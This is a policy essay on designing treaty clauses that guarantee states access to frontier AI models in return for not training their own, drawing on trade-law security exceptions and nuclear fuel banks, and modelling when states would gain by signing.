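Trade agreements show how hard it is to limit security grounds for stopping supply. Article XXI of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade lets a state take any action "which it considers necessary for the protection of its essential security interests" in certain situations, such as war or an emergency in international relations. The General Agreement on Trade in Services, which covers trade more like API access, has a similar exception.

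The United States has long argued that only the state itself can judge when the national security exception applies. In 2019 a World Trade Organization panel partly disagreed, in a case where Russia had invoked the exception against Ukraine. The panel held that it could check whether an emergency existed and whether the measures were plausibly connected to it, but it still ruled for Russia. In 2022, panels rejected the American use of the exception to defend tariffs on steel and aluminium. The United States refused to accept the rulings and appealed to a body that no longer had any judges, which left the cases unresolved.

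An access clause with the same exception would therefore do little to prevent another June. But no American government is likely to sign a clause that lets foreigners overrule it on national security. A more realistic design would let the supplying state act on its own judgement but require it to compensate the states it cuts off. Trade law does this with safeguards, which are temporary limits on imports to protect a struggling industry. A state may impose them but has to offer its trading partners compensation, and if the two sides can't agree, the partners may eventually withdraw concessions of equal value.

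The treaty could require a state that stops supply to pay for a comparable service and, after a set period, to release the recipient from its promise not to train its own frontier models. Most recipients couldn't afford to train one, so the payment would matter more to them. The treaty should also require the supplying state to name the users it fears and give a small panel a summary of its reasons, without revealing its sources. Lutnick's letter was about Chinese and Russian intelligence, and having to name users would have made it difficult to include Japanese hospitals in the cutoff.

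### A company's commercial choice

Companies also retire models, leave markets and go bankrupt. The University of Surrey describes some frontier laboratories as fragile, with business models that have depended on huge investment. A company that retires an old model shouldn't have to justify the decision to an international panel, but it should give long notice, and the supplying state should find an equally capable replacement. If the company is insolvent, the state would have to keep the machines running until it finds one.

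Outsiders may not be able to tell whether a supplier stopped access for commercial or political reasons. Anthropic gave no public explanation when it withheld Mythos 5.1 from Britain's AI Security Institute in September, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. Outsiders therefore couldn't be sure that it was following the White House's request. A recipient cut off this way wouldn't know which rule to appeal under. The treaty could solve this by holding the supplying state responsible for every stop, whoever decided on it.

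### A specimen clause, applied to June

The periods below are again placeholders.

1. Grounds: Supply may stop only because of a breach by the recipient, a safety flaw, a threat to the supplying state's security or a company's commercial decision. The supplying state shall name the ground within 24 hours.
2. Breach: The expert committee shall first find that the restraining state has broken an essential promise. The parties may then suspend supply on 90 days' notice.
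3. Safety flaw: The company or the supplying state may stop a model at once, for domestic and foreign users alike, and shall give the review panel its evidence within 48 hours. The stop shall end after seven days unless the panel confirms that the flaw is serious.
4. National security: The supplying state may stop supply to named users at once and shall give the panel its reasons within 48 hours. If the panel has not accepted them after 30 days, the supplying state shall pay for a comparable service, and the restraining state may suspend its limit on training towards all parties. A flaw that domestic users could also exploit falls under paragraph 3.
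5. Commercial decisions: The company shall give 12 months' notice, and the supplying state shall provide an equally capable vetted model on the same terms.
6. Substitute: During a stop under paragraph 3 or 4, the supplier shall provide its best unaffected vetted model, with the same capacity and at no higher price.
7. Return: When a stop ends, domestic and foreign users shall regain the service at the same time, within 48 hours.

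Suppose a restraining state had agreed to this clause with the United States before June, and that its hospitals used Fable 5 and its cyber agency used Mythos 5.

| Date | What happened | Under the clause |
|---|---|---|
| 12 June | Commerce restricted foreigners, and Anthropic switched off both models for everyone | Both models go off for everyone, and the hospitals move to Opus 4.8 |
| 14 June | Anthropic still had no written details of the concern | The panel has the Amazon report and the government's evaluation |
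| 19 June | Both models were still off | The stop ends unless the panel has confirmed a serious flaw |
| 26 June | Approved American organisations regained Mythos 5 | The state's cyber agency regains it with them, if it was still off |
| 1 July | Fable 5 began to return worldwide, but foreign partners still lacked Mythos 5 | Both models are back for all users by 2 July at the latest |

The clause would have changed almost nothing on the first evening. If the panel had agreed with Anthropic about the flaw, the hospitals would have had Fable 5 back by 21 June, ten days earlier than they did. The cyber agency would have gained more, since even the EU's agency, ENISA, didn't get Mythos 5 until September.

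Without the last sentence of paragraph 4, Commerce could have chosen the national security ground, because Lutnick's letter cited foreign military intelligence, and the whole 19-day outage would have fitted within the 30 days. Even with it, Commerce could still argue that a jailbreak is far more dangerous when used by a hostile intelligence service than by an American hobbyist. The panel would have to rule on that argument in the first day or two, before it examined the flaw itself.

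## How a recipient can protect itself against its supplier

Rules on stopping supply protect the recipient only while the supplier obeys them. If the supplier ignores a panel's ruling, the recipient can rely only on what it arranged beforehand, and the longer it has used the service, the weaker its position.

### How dependence grows

In the first year, a tax office that automates its letters could return to the old method within weeks, because its clerks still know the work. By the fifth year, many of those clerks have retired, and the office's deadlines depend on getting answers within seconds. Its engineers have also tailored thousands of instructions to one model, so switching even to a better one would take months of testing. Arthur Mensch runs the French AI company Mistral, which sells an alternative to American models. In a July 2026 interview with The Economist, he raised a fair question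 about what would happen to industry if America cut a country off: "Are your factories going to still run?"

The state also gradually loses its ability to resume development. Researchers with no frontier model to train go abroad or change jobs, and the cost of returning rises. If Abecassis and colleagues' projection is right, a state that stopped in 2025 and returned in 2028 would pay about 13 times as much for a leading training run. The Economist considers a state-backed attempt to catch up with the American frontier already doomed, because OpenAI and Anthropic have each raised well over $100 billion.

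If a recipient left, the supplier would lose only one of many customers. Even if the threat of leaving influenced the supplier at signing, it might have almost no effect five years later.

### What a state loses by leaving

MIRI's treaty drafts show how much a state can have to give up in order to leave. Under *Article XV* of the draft in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a party may withdraw on 12 months' notice if extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests. During those months, the party must help the treaty's agency certify that the party will be unable to build or run dangerous AI. It must place all its covered chip clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment under control that the agency approves, or make them permanently inoperable. After leaving, it still faces "protective actions" if there is credible evidence that it is working towards superintelligence.

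These terms make sense in a treaty that halts development for everyone, because a state that withdrew with a large cluster could start the very project the treaty is meant to prevent. In an access clause they would punish the wrong party, because a state whose supplier had cheated would lose the shared model and then the machines it could have used to run a substitute. The draft covers any cluster above 16 H100-equivalents. If each chip produced 500 tokens a second, a cluster of 16 would produce about 21 billion tokens a month, or 2 per cent of the trillion that a medium-sized government might use.

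An access clause needs a separate exit for a state whose supplier has broken the agreement. The state could keep its chips and use them to run existing models under inspection, and the supplier would have to keep providing access throughout the notice period.

### A second supplier

The simplest protection is to buy from both an American and a Chinese company. If each had a 5 per cent chance of stopping supply in a given year, and the two risks were independent, both would stop in the same year once in 400 years on average. The recipient would have to test every important service on two models and train staff on both.

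The risks of losing each supplier may not be independent, though. A supplying state could make exclusivity a condition of access, or treat the use of a rival's model as a security problem and stop supply. Forethought's plan would go further and leave customers with no second supplier. One of its main aims is at least a short-term monopoly on AGI development, so that the project can slow down when it needs to, which may be good for safety.

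Buyers of nuclear fuel noticed the same conflict. *Multilateralization of the Nuclear Fuel Cycle* (Yudin 2010), a study for the UN's disarmament research institute, points out that reliable, cheap fuel requires many suppliers, while American proposals at the time were meant to limit their number. Four firms already had about 97 per cent of the uranium enrichment market, and some buyers suspected that non-proliferation was a cover for a cartel.

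A recipient may also have something that its supplier needs. The Netherlands has ASML's chipmaking machines, and South Korea has memory chips. The Economist adds that any large customer gains some leverage, because AI companies need the revenue and will lobby their own government against cutting that customer off. Most states that agree not to build their own models would have no such industry, and many would be small customers.

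### Data centres at home

A state that owns a data centre can switch to an open-weight model without anyone's permission. The best of these are only some months behind the frontier, so the state could keep its services running at lower quality. At 500 tokens a second per chip, generating a trillion tokens a month would take about 770 chips running continuously, and perhaps two or three times as many to meet peak demand during office hours.

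A recipient should have its backup data centre built before any dispute with its supplier, because connecting one to the grid can take years. According to The Economist, the average wait is two years in America, three in India and Britain, and three and a half in Germany and South Korea. The magazine considers subsidies unnecessary because AI companies will pay for the capacity. But if the state rents its machines to those companies in normal times, it needs a contract that lets it take them back immediately. It should also run a few real services on the open model for a day every few months, since an untested backup may not work.

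Hosting a model at home also depends on buying chips, most of which are American designs. On 16 November 2026, the US Commerce Department released a rule on remote access to advanced chips (summarised in The Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0*, 2026). The rule extends licence requirements for advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which the department considers more likely than most to let chips reach forbidden buyers. About 45 countries now face such requirements, whoever the buyer is.

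For the five new countries, the rule makes an exception when the company receiving or using the chips is headquartered in the United States and certain reports are filed. This makes it easiest for a state to host models with the companies it wants protection from. An American cloud company could equip a data centre in São Paulo without a licence, while the Brazilian government would need a licence to equip its own.

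The rule also affects the use of a second supplier. A chip seller anywhere in the world needs a licence if it knows that a data centre will provide more than 12 million units of "aggregate TPP", a measure of processing power, to companies with headquarters in China or certain other countries. An H100 counts for roughly 15,800 units, so the limit is about 760 chips. A Chinese company that served one medium-sized government from a local data centre would reach that limit. If a ministry downloaded a Chinese open-weight model and ran it itself, its chips would apparently not count towards the limit, because no Chinese company would be using them.

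The Legal 500 notes that a data centre which won't disclose enough about its customers is treated as needing a licence. Officials are to judge applications case by case, and the rule doesn't specify how they will weigh them. But most applications for the United Arab Emirates carry a presumption of approval, and a state that agrees not to build its own models could ask for at least the same presumption in the treaty.

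### Weights in escrow

Open-weight models protect a recipient only up to their own level of capability. To protect access to the shared model, the parties could place an encrypted copy of its weights with a neutral agent. If the supplier stopped providing access without cause, the agent would release the key and the recipient would run the model in its own country.

Commercial software buyers use similar escrow arrangements in case a vendor goes bankrupt. The default is important because a supplier can end access to a hosted copy by letting its keys expire. An escrow agreement could instead require the agent to release the key after, say, 30 days without supply, unless the review panel tells it not to. The supplier would then have to win its case before the panel to keep the weights from the recipient.

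The deposit must include the software that runs the model, and it must be made in advance, because a government that orders a cut-off is unlikely to license the export of the weights at the same time. Britain proposed a similar form of advance consent for nuclear fuel. Under its plan, as Yudin describes it, supplier governments would promise not to block enrichment services as long as the buyer kept its non-proliferation commitments, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) would judge whether the buyer had kept them.

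Escrow is risky for the supplier. A mistaken release of the weights cannot be undone, and the escrow agent's copy gives thieves another target. A recipient might also provoke a dispute to obtain the weights. The parties could reduce these risks by depositing only the previous vetted model and excluding any model with an unfixed safety flaw.

### Split keys and shared switches

Forethought's plan has two technical safeguards against defection by the United States, such as seizing the project's data centres after building AGI. If technically feasible, the project would encrypt the model's weights and split them among the nine founding members, and two-thirds of the founders would have to agree before anyone could decrypt them. The leaders of all the founding members would also have access to switches that shut down the data centres.

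The usual way to do something like the first is to encrypt the weights with a single key and split the key among the nine governments. The key is the value at zero of a polynomial of degree five, and each government holds one point on the polynomial's curve. Any six governments can combine their points to determine the curve and recover the key, but five learn nothing about the key because their points are consistent with every possible value.

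Encryption protects weights better in storage than in use. A chip has to decrypt the model to run it, and half of the project's computing power would be in the United States, where the authorities could try to copy the weights from a running machine or disconnect a switch. Sealed hardware would make this harder. Forethought's treaty text includes neither safeguard.

States outside the project that agree not to build their own models would hold no part of the key and no switch. The switches might make their supply less reliable. The plan doesn't specify whether one government could use its switch alone. If it could, and each of the nine had a 2 per cent chance of doing so in a given year, the service would have about a one in six chance of a shutdown every year. Giving recipients a switch would help only if it also stopped the supplier's use of the model, since a recipient can't deter the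 supplier by threatening to shut down only its own services. Washington seems unlikely to grant that power to thirty states in return for promises most of them could keep without giving anything up.

### Money and a way back

Payments can protect a recipient if they continue after access ends. Forethought's reserved equity doesn't offer this protection, because a country that loses its good standing also loses its share. A clause could instead give the recipient a permanent portion of the equity for each year of restraint. It could also require the supplying state to deposit a bond, which the recipient would collect if access were stopped without justification. For a service that costs $20 million a month, a bond covering two years would be $480 million.

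If the supplier posts a bond, the money has to be held out of its reach. Western governments froze about $300 billion of Russia's central bank reserves in 2022, which shows that legal title to money held abroad may be worth little in a conflict. Even if the recipient collects the bond, it can't buy a replacement frontier model if nobody else sells one.

A recipient could protect itself by owning part of its supplier, an approach with a mixed record in the nuclear industry. Belgium, Spain, Italy and Iran were part owners of Eurodif, an enrichment company in France. But France held most of the shares, French law governed the company, and only France had access to the technology, according to Yudin. Iran lent the venture $1 billion in the 1970s. After its 1979 revolution, it quarrelled with France over money and deliveries, and eventually got a refund but no fuel. The Netherlands, Germany and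 Britain founded Urenco under an agreement that gave all three equal status. A part owner of an AI project would want terms like Urenco's, but a state is unlikely to get them if all it contributes is a promise not to build its own models.

A state with a substantial AI programme can also close it in steps. It could first freeze large training runs while keeping its chips and staff, then move the chips to other work only once the supplier had delivered the promised capacity. The hardware is easy to preserve because chips that run a shared model can usually train models too. Skilled staff are harder to keep, but a national institute that tests shared models and trains small ones below the treaty's limit would give some staff a reason to stay.

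The supplier may see such an institute as a hedge. Yudin describes the nuclear version of this worry, in which a state with enrichment technology keeps every promise but remains a "screwdriver turn" from a weapon. An AI hedge is weaker because a team that doesn't advance falls further behind as frontier models improve.

### The fuel bank in Kazakhstan

Governments have built a physical safeguard against political cut-offs in nuclear fuel, a comparable trade. The IAEA owns a reserve of low-enriched uranium, the main ingredient of reactor fuel, at a metallurgical plant in Ust-Kamenogorsk, Kazakhstan. Jawerth, in *Fully Stocked and Operational*, reports that the reserve holds 90 tonnes, enough to fill one typical 1,000-megawatt reactor or to reload it three times. Donors pledged $150 million to set up the reserve and run it until 2036.

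A state can draw on the IAEA's uranium bank only if exceptional circumstances have disrupted fuel supply to a power plant and it can't buy fuel on the market or from another government. The state must also have a comprehensive inspection agreement, a clean finding in the latest inspection report and no open inspection issue before the agency's Board of Governors. The director general decides whether it qualifies. The state pays the full cost of restocking the bank, may use the uranium only for power reactor fuel, and can't enrich it further or pass it on without permission.

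These conditions are attractive mainly because they take the decision away from the supplier. But politics can still affect a release, because an unresolved accusation before the Board is enough to block it. In 2010 Iran's envoy complained that the bank created "obstacles and political tensions" among members, alluding to his country's exclusion.

The Associated Press's *IAEA board approves nuclear fuel bank* attributes that exclusion to doubts about whether Iran's nuclear programme was purely peaceful. An access clause should require a finding against the recipient, not just unresolved doubts, before the recipient loses its backup.

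No state appears to have used the bank. The Astana Times' *IAEA Low-Enriched Uranium Bank Stores 90 Tons of Nuclear Fuel* reports the plant operator's statement that no state had requested the reserve since the bank opened in December 2019. This is weak evidence of whether the bank protects recipients, because it was a backup for a market that already worked well. Horner's *IAEA Board Approves Fuel Bank Plan* quotes an IAEA memo that calls it "designed to be used rarely". The bank may have discouraged political cut-offs, or suppliers may not have been considering any.

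The bank also doesn't cover the whole supply chain. Reactors need fuel rods, and Trend pointed out that a state which received uranium would have no guarantee that one of the few manufacturers would turn it into rods. Another weakness is that deliveries to and from the site rely on transit agreements with Russia and China.

### Why many states distrusted fuel guarantees

In 2004 President George W. Bush proposed that nuclear exporters guarantee fuel to states that renounced enrichment and reprocessing, technologies that can also produce material for bombs. Several later plans contained a similar condition. Many states without these technologies objected that the nuclear treaty had given them a right to peaceful technology, and that the plans would create a second division between haves and have-nots, on top of the one over weapons. According to Yudin, Mohamed ElBaradei, then head of the IAEA,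 concluded that any mechanism that "smacks of inequality or dependency will never get off the ground".

*Multilateral nuclear fuel supply guarantees & spent fuel management* notes that some buyers expected suppliers to cut them off for political reasons, while others thought the guarantees were a pretext for taking away their right to build their own plants. A larger stockpile can ease only the fear of being cut off.

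The IAEA's fuel bank won approval after its sponsors dropped the demand that recipients renounce making their own fuel. Its founding document promised that states' rights to develop their own fuel production "shall not in any way be compromised or diminished". In December 2010, 28 members of the Board voted for the bank, none voted against and six abstained, Horner reports. A year earlier, eight had opposed a Russian reserve at Angarsk in Siberia, although it didn't require renunciation either. Suspicion that fuel banks came with this condition persisted, and Ta (2012), an analyst writing about developing countries, had to correct an earlier essay that wrongly said they required customers to give up enrichment.

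This is a discouraging precedent for an access clause, which depends on the condition that the fuel bank had to abandon. The comparison is imperfect, because no treaty gives states a right to frontier models and many more countries could build a basic enrichment plant than could train a frontier model. But states such as Brazil and South Africa, which abstained in 2010, would probably see the clause as a similar offer.

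### Could a bank hold models?

A "model bank" would hold encrypted weights under an international agency's control and release them to any state that had refrained from building its own frontier models and whose supplier had cut off access without cause. It would differ from the fuel bank in several ways.

| | Fuel bank | Model bank |
|---|---|---|
| Stock | 90 tonnes of low-enriched uranium | Encrypted weights and the software to run them |
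| How many it can serve | One large reactor | Every recipient at once, given enough chips |
| How long the stock keeps | Many years | Months as a near-frontier model, longer for routine work |
| What else the recipient needs | A manufacturer of fuel rods | Chips and electricity |
| After a mistaken release | The loss is limited to the uranium | The supplier can't recover the weights |

Stored uranium needs little attention. Inspectors used ultrasound to check the bank's 60 cylinders for leaks in 2023 and 2024, and the full 90 tonnes were still there in January 2026, according to *Безопасность, не вызывающая сомнений* (Вологодская, 2026), an article in a Kazakh newspaper. An AI model stored for as long would by then be worth less than one that anybody could download.

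The bank would therefore need a new deposit whenever a model passed its safety tests. A supplier planning a cut-off could stop making deposits first, so a missed deposit should itself count as a breach. Even then, free models would catch up with the bank's models within months of the last deposit, unless the treaty banned publishing free models.

How much this matters depends on the service. A model that can sort the tax office's letters today will still be able to sort them in three years, and keeping it would avoid the cost of moving to an unfamiliar one. A cyber agency would get much less from an old model. The bank would help a state keep services running but would do little to keep it near the frontier.

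The agency would also need chips to avoid repeating the problem with the fuel rods. It could own a reserve of them big enough for the largest recipient and rent it out in normal times, provided it could reclaim the machines within a day. Cutting off all thirty states at once would overwhelm the reserve, just as cutting off more than a few reactors would overwhelm the fuel bank in Kazakhstan.

### A supplier that no longer fears the consequences

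All these protections depend on the supplier having something to lose. If it used AI to speed up its own research until its economy, weapons and cyber defences were far ahead of everyone else's, it could cut off the recipients, ignore the panel and forfeit the bond without much harm to itself. *Treaty-Following AI* notes that states behind in AI might doubt any promise to share its benefits, because the promise becomes harder to enforce as the gap grows. In that case, a recipient would have given up its own programme in the years before it most needed one.

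That paper proposes building the supplier's commitment to share into the technology. If the supplier's AI agents refused any action that broke the treaty, the commitment could become nearly irrevocable. This depends on agents that interpret treaties reliably, which the paper treats as an open technical question. The supplier also trains the agents, so it could secretly train others without the restriction. An official with access to the data centre can also stop supply by hand, without using an agent.

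A more practical protection is for the recipient to receive as much as possible early. Chips already on its territory, model weights in its possession and money in its accounts don't depend on the supplier's later goodwill. Early delivery increases the supplier's risk, since the recipient could break its promise and keep what it had received. Some of that risk is reasonable if the recipient is dismantling a programme it can't easily rebuild.

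States in the chip supply chain could also act together while the supplier still needs them. Forethought suggests that other democracies form a coalition before negotiating with the United States, and lists threats they could make, such as withholding chipmaking machines or supplying China instead. These threats would weaken if a dominant supplier learned to make everything itself, but new chip factories take years to build, even with very good advice.

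It is also possible that such a supplier would keep its promise, because reserving 2.5 per cent of its computing capacity might be a trivial expense for a state that rich. But the recipients would then depend on its generosity, and it might still cut them off to punish a vote at the United Nations or to stop them from catching up.

A recipient can best protect itself by reacting before its supplier's lead becomes decisive. A clause could release recipients from their limit on training if the supplier's internal models moved more than an agreed distance ahead of the shared ones, for example 15 points on Epoch AI's index. Evaluators inside the companies would have to measure that distance, and the supplier would have to let them report it. This would give some warning to the few states able to restart a serious programme. It would do little for the rest, though they would have been just as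 exposed to a dominant supplier if they had never signed.

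## Would access change a state's decision?

A state deciding whether to sign an access clause has to compare it with staying out. Most states would have some AI either way, and most would never build a frontier model. A simple test brings the main considerations together. A state gains by joining if

p × (A − A₀) + S − F > 0

- A is the yearly value of the access that the clause promises, minus what the state pays for it.
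- A₀ is the value of the best access the state could get without joining, also minus the price. This is its outside option.
- p is the chance that supply lasts.
- S is the safety the state gains from other countries' restraint, counting only restraint that depends on its own signature.
- F is the value of the frontier development it gives up.

Even a reliable supplier may provide a fairly low share of the promised service over a long period. With a 5 per cent chance each year of a permanent cut-off, the state can expect about 76 per cent of the promised service over ten years. War can also interrupt service. *Sovereignty, Access, and Extreme Risks* (Stauffacher, 2026), a paper from the ICT4Peace Foundation, describes strikes on data centres in the Gulf during the hostilities of June 2026. The outages spread to banks, payment systems and transport in neighbouring countries that had no part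 in the conflict.

S, the value to a state of the extra restraint its signature brings about in other countries, is usually small, because the state benefits from their restraint whether it signs or not. Its signature could matter if the treaty needs a minimum number of ratifications. Suppose the others' restraint is worth $10 billion a year to a state, and its signature has a 5 per cent chance of deciding whether the treaty takes effect. S is then $0.5 billion a year.

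F, the value a state gives up by ending its own programme, depends on how likely the government thinks the programme is to succeed. A programme that costs $1 billion a year and has a 5 per cent chance of producing something worth $100 billion a year has an expected net value of $4 billion a year. F can't be less than zero, because a state could close a wasteful programme without signing a treaty.

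### Three states

The table applies the test to three imaginary states. All figures are invented, and amounts of money are in billions of dollars a year. For the rival, A₀ excludes the rival's own frontier programme, which is already included in F.

| | No AI programme | Middle power with a modest programme | Rival at the frontier |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 20 | 200 |
| A₀ | 0.8 | 17 | 120 |
| p | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
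| S | 0 | 0.5 | 20 |
| F | 0 | 4 | 400 |
| Result | +0.16 | −1.1 | −340 |
| Value of A needed to break even | 0.8 | 21.4 | 880 |

The state with no programme should sign, since it gains $160 million a year on average and gives up nothing. This assumes that it returns to its outside option if supply stops. If joining had made it more dependent, the test would need another term, −(1 − p) × L, where L is the extra loss from a cut-off. With these numbers, the state should stay out if L is more than $0.8 billion a year, the value of its outside option.

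The middle power falls $1.1 billion short, close enough that the terms of the clause could change its decision. The supplier could close the gap by adding a restricted cyber model or more computing capacity, or by paying the state a little over $1.1 billion a year, provided the payments continued if supply stopped. Even completely certain supply would leave the state $0.5 billion short.

More reliable supply would not persuade the rival, because the result would be −300 even if supply were certain. To persuade the rival at the original p, access would have to be worth more than four times its value in the table.

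An access clause is most likely to change the decision of a state whose programme is real but not very promising. A state that could not build a frontier model anyway would be easy to persuade, but its promise would not change what it does. Restraint by a rival would matter most to the supplier, but access would fall far short of compensating the rival for giving up its own models.

The first state's restraint could become more valuable later. If the cost of reaching a given level of performance keeps falling tenfold every two years, as Ho and colleagues' figure suggests, a training run that cost $480 million in 2025 would cost about $5 million in 2029. A state with no programme today could then afford to build a model that is dangerous by today's standards. If a treaty had stopped frontier models from advancing in the meantime, that model could be one of the strongest in the world. A supplier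 might therefore reasonably offer access in return for such a state's promise before the state is able to build.

The rival's S is also a problem because the rival most wants the supplier to stop building, and under an access clause the supplier continues. If both stopped, S might be worth hundreds of billions of dollars to the rival, and it might agree. But the supplier would then have no newer model to share. For two states at the frontier, mutual restraint is a better basis for an agreement than access.

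### What states can get without joining

Most states have a good alternative to such a deal, because they can already buy the models on general sale or download open-weight ones that trail the frontier by some months. For those models, the clause would add a lower price, reserved capacity and more reliable service, but no new technology.

China has been trying to improve that option. On 17 June 2026, as the G7 summit in France ended, Chinese foreign minister Wang Yi said China was speeding up work on a global AI cooperation organisation and invited every country to join. In *China pitches free AI for the developing world*, Stan (2026) contrasts China's cheap or free models with the G7's discussion of American models for "trusted partners". The timing helped China, because the US government had just cut off foreign users of Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

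A supplier has to take China's offer into account even if few governments formally accept it, because a country can download a Chinese model without giving up its own programme. The country may still worry about security flaws or political bias in the model, and it has to find chips to run it. But each improvement in the free models reduces A − A₀, the value that treaty access adds to what a state could get without it, so the supplier has to promise more to have the same effect.

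A November 2026 brief from the United Nations' Independent International Scientific Panel on AI also makes refusing the deal look more attractive. Xinhua's *Frontier models not only route to AI capacity* (2026) reports that the panel described three alternatives to frontier models: using existing systems, running or adapting open models, and building national ones. The panel considered the economy-wide productivity gains from frontier models uncertain, and said countries could adapt language models at modest cost with open models, rented computing and carefully chosen local data. In the panel's view, work on data is the most reusable investment but currently attracts the least money.

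If the panel is right, many governments should value frontier access less than suppliers expect. A farm advisory service that lacks records of local crops won't give much better advice by switching to a newer model. The argument is weaker for cyber defence, where an attacker may have the newer model. A government could accept the panel's advice for its schools and farms and still want frontier access to defend its power grid.

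Other offers of help are much smaller or less certain. The UN supports a network of 27 centres of excellence in five regions, according to WAM's *UN chief urges global AI safety framework as risks outpace safeguards* (2026). Secretary-General António Guterres has also proposed a fund for AI capacity, with a target of about $3 billion in initial pledges, but Berliner Zeitung's *Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit* reports that the plan names no donors. Stauffacher counts 118 countries that belong to none of the major international initiatives on AI governance. If the fund raised that much and divided it equally among them, each would get about $25 million. At Claude Opus 5.5's list price, that would buy little more than a month of output for a medium-sized government.

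In February 2026, 88 countries and international organisations endorsed a declaration at the AI Impact Summit in Delhi. The declaration took note of a charter for spreading basic AI resources more widely, which it called "voluntary and non-binding", according to Business Standard's *AI Summit declaration urges democratising resources and trusted AI systems*. Such initiatives would not give a government the newest models, but they do mean that a poor country can expect some help without promising not to build frontier models.

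### What the promised access would add

The gap between A and A₀ is largest for models that a state can't buy at all. The best evidence that governments value access to such models is their efforts to get Mythos in 2026, at the G7 and in the European Union's negotiations with Anthropic. They wouldn't have put that much diplomatic effort into getting Mythos if an open-weight model could easily replace it.

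But the episode doesn't show how much they would give up for the access they requested, because nobody had made it conditional on ending frontier training. Most of the countries involved were also rich allies with banks, power companies and cyber agencies able to use the model. France reacted to the June cut-off by planning to spend more on its own AI industry, which suggests that strong demand for access can coincide with a higher value for F.

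Poorer countries might get less from the same model. The World Development Report 2026 counts 500 incident response teams in high-income countries and six in low-income ones, according to HeadTopics' *UN Secretary-General to Host AI Safety Summit in Barbados*. These teams investigate cyberattacks and help victims recover. A cyber model can find a flaw in a hospital's network, but someone still has to check the finding and repair the system without shutting down the wards.

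Language also affects the value of access. Vukosi Marivate of the University of Pretoria, a member of the UN panel, said that models perform much worse in African languages and Caribbean creoles. A supplier could therefore make access more valuable by paying for local training data, testing and staff, which would be cheaper than sharing a more dangerous model. Stauffacher similarly argues that donated hardware is useless without electricity, internet connections and engineers, and about a third of humanity is still offline.

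### What a state would really give up

Stauffacher distinguishes three meanings of "sovereign AI": control of infrastructure, the ability to train frontier models, and the right to regulate. A state that accepted an access clause could keep its data centres and its laws but would give up frontier training. Stauffacher sees frontier training as the source of the competition that makes states reluctant to accept outside safety rules.

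A treaty might not restrict much of what governments call a national AI programme. At the Bridgetown summit in November, the United Arab Emirates presented its Falcon family of models, including one for Arabic and a new one for the Emirati dialect, according to WAM's *Noura Al Kaabi participates in Bridgetown Special Summit on AI Safety* (2026). Two Swiss universities developed Apertus and published its weights, data and training method. Forethought's training limit would probably not restrict projects like these. Miotti's much lower limit would restrict far more national work, and F would be higher.

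For a programme that aims at the frontier, F depends heavily on how likely the government thinks it is to succeed. The middle power in the example believed it had a 5 per cent chance. If it thought the chance was 1 per cent, F would fall to zero and the test would give +2.9. At 10 per cent, F would be $9 billion and the test would give −6.1. Two governments with identical laboratories could therefore make opposite decisions. A government that shared The Economist's view that state-backed attempts to catch up are doomed would have more reason to sign, but the minister who founded the laboratory may be more optimistic.

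If the supplier gives more to states with larger programmes, states have a reason to exaggerate theirs, and a government could start one just to be rewarded for closing it. Basing benefits on the size of each state's programme before negotiations began would reduce this problem. It would also penalise states that had deliberately not built a programme, so the clause should give them a minimum level of benefits.

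A rival near the frontier has much better reason to believe it can catch up. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* reports that Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, thinks China is still close enough to believe this. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent considers China's chip industry "probably many years behind", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. But Bessent is a party to the competition, and China's decision would depend on its own estimate of how far behind it is.

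The leading states also value frontier AI for its military and political uses, which makes F hard to express in money. A government that believes the winner of the AI race will dominate the others would not leave the race in return for discounted API access, even under a well-written contract.

### Access as the price of broad consent

Stauffacher argues that most countries will reject binding rules on extreme AI risks if the leading states appear to be "pulling up the ladder behind them". He wants rules for systems that use at least 10²⁶ to 10²⁷ FLOP in training and have capabilities well beyond earlier models. In return, other countries would get access that is "real, funded, and early". He cites Article IV of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty as a model, but also as a warning, because many countries in the Global South think the nuclear powers never delivered enough of the technology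 they promised.

His case is strongest for the small states taken together. A supplier may gain almost nothing from any one state's restraint, but it could gain a great deal from their combined consent, which would leave fewer places where a company could move a forbidden training run and make sanctions against a violator easier to enforce. A supplier might therefore rationally offer access to a state that has nothing to renounce, in return for its inspections, port controls and political support.

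The access he has in mind includes help with adapting open models, shared regional computing centres, and open models that development banks would fund as public goods. This is different from using a supplier's newest vetted model. The NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance* similarly proposes one framework for testing frontier models and another for sharing computing, data and skills.

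These benefits would probably help poor countries more than API access to a frontier model would, but they give a state little reason to sign. Members and outsiders can both use an open model, so publishing one raises A₀ as well as A. The regional computing centres are easier to reserve for members. A treaty could combine the two by giving open models to everyone and subsidised computing to states that accept the rules. Stauffacher proposes negotiating the risk rules and the access commitments as a single bargain, which would at least prevent the leading states from securing the rules while postponing access.

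### Is access enough without a share of power?

A state with a serious AI programme may want power-sharing as well as the benefit-sharing that monitored API access provides. It could ask for a vote on training and deployment, its own copy of the weights, or new military capabilities. The two kinds of sharing overlap, since a permanent and very large payment can also make a country more powerful.

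If the United States asked China to close its frontier programme in return for API access, China would have to consider that the United States might later break its promise and keep a technology that nobody else could match. In a tense enough situation, a government with that fear might even consider attacking the supplier's data centres before the lead became decisive. A cheaper API would not reduce the fear, but a real share of control might, because it would let China object before the most dangerous decisions were made.

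In the numerical example, even a certain supply of models left the rival $300 billion a year short of what it would need to accept the deal. A share of power would have to be worth at least that much to it. That share might consist of joint ownership of the next model, equal votes on its use and computers in both countries. The two states would then be running a joint programme to build models, and the access clause would be a minor part of their agreement.

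The supplier has reason to object to giving recipients a veto. It offers access partly to keep its lead, and it may believe that the lead gives it time to work on safety. A recipient could also use its veto to delay an urgent safety decision or obtain unrelated concessions.

A smaller share of power might be enough for the middle power. If a seat on the panel that judges supply disputes raised p from 0.8 to 0.95, and the state valued its say over testing and deployment at another $1 billion a year, the result would be just positive, at +0.35. The seat alone would not be enough, but the supplier would probably give up less by granting it than by providing the additional access or money needed to make up the difference. The Marshall Plan, sometimes cited as proof that generous benefits can also serve the giver, differs from an access clause because it helped Western Europe rebuild its industries,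 while a state accepting the clause would agree to stop developing one.

### Excluding outsiders

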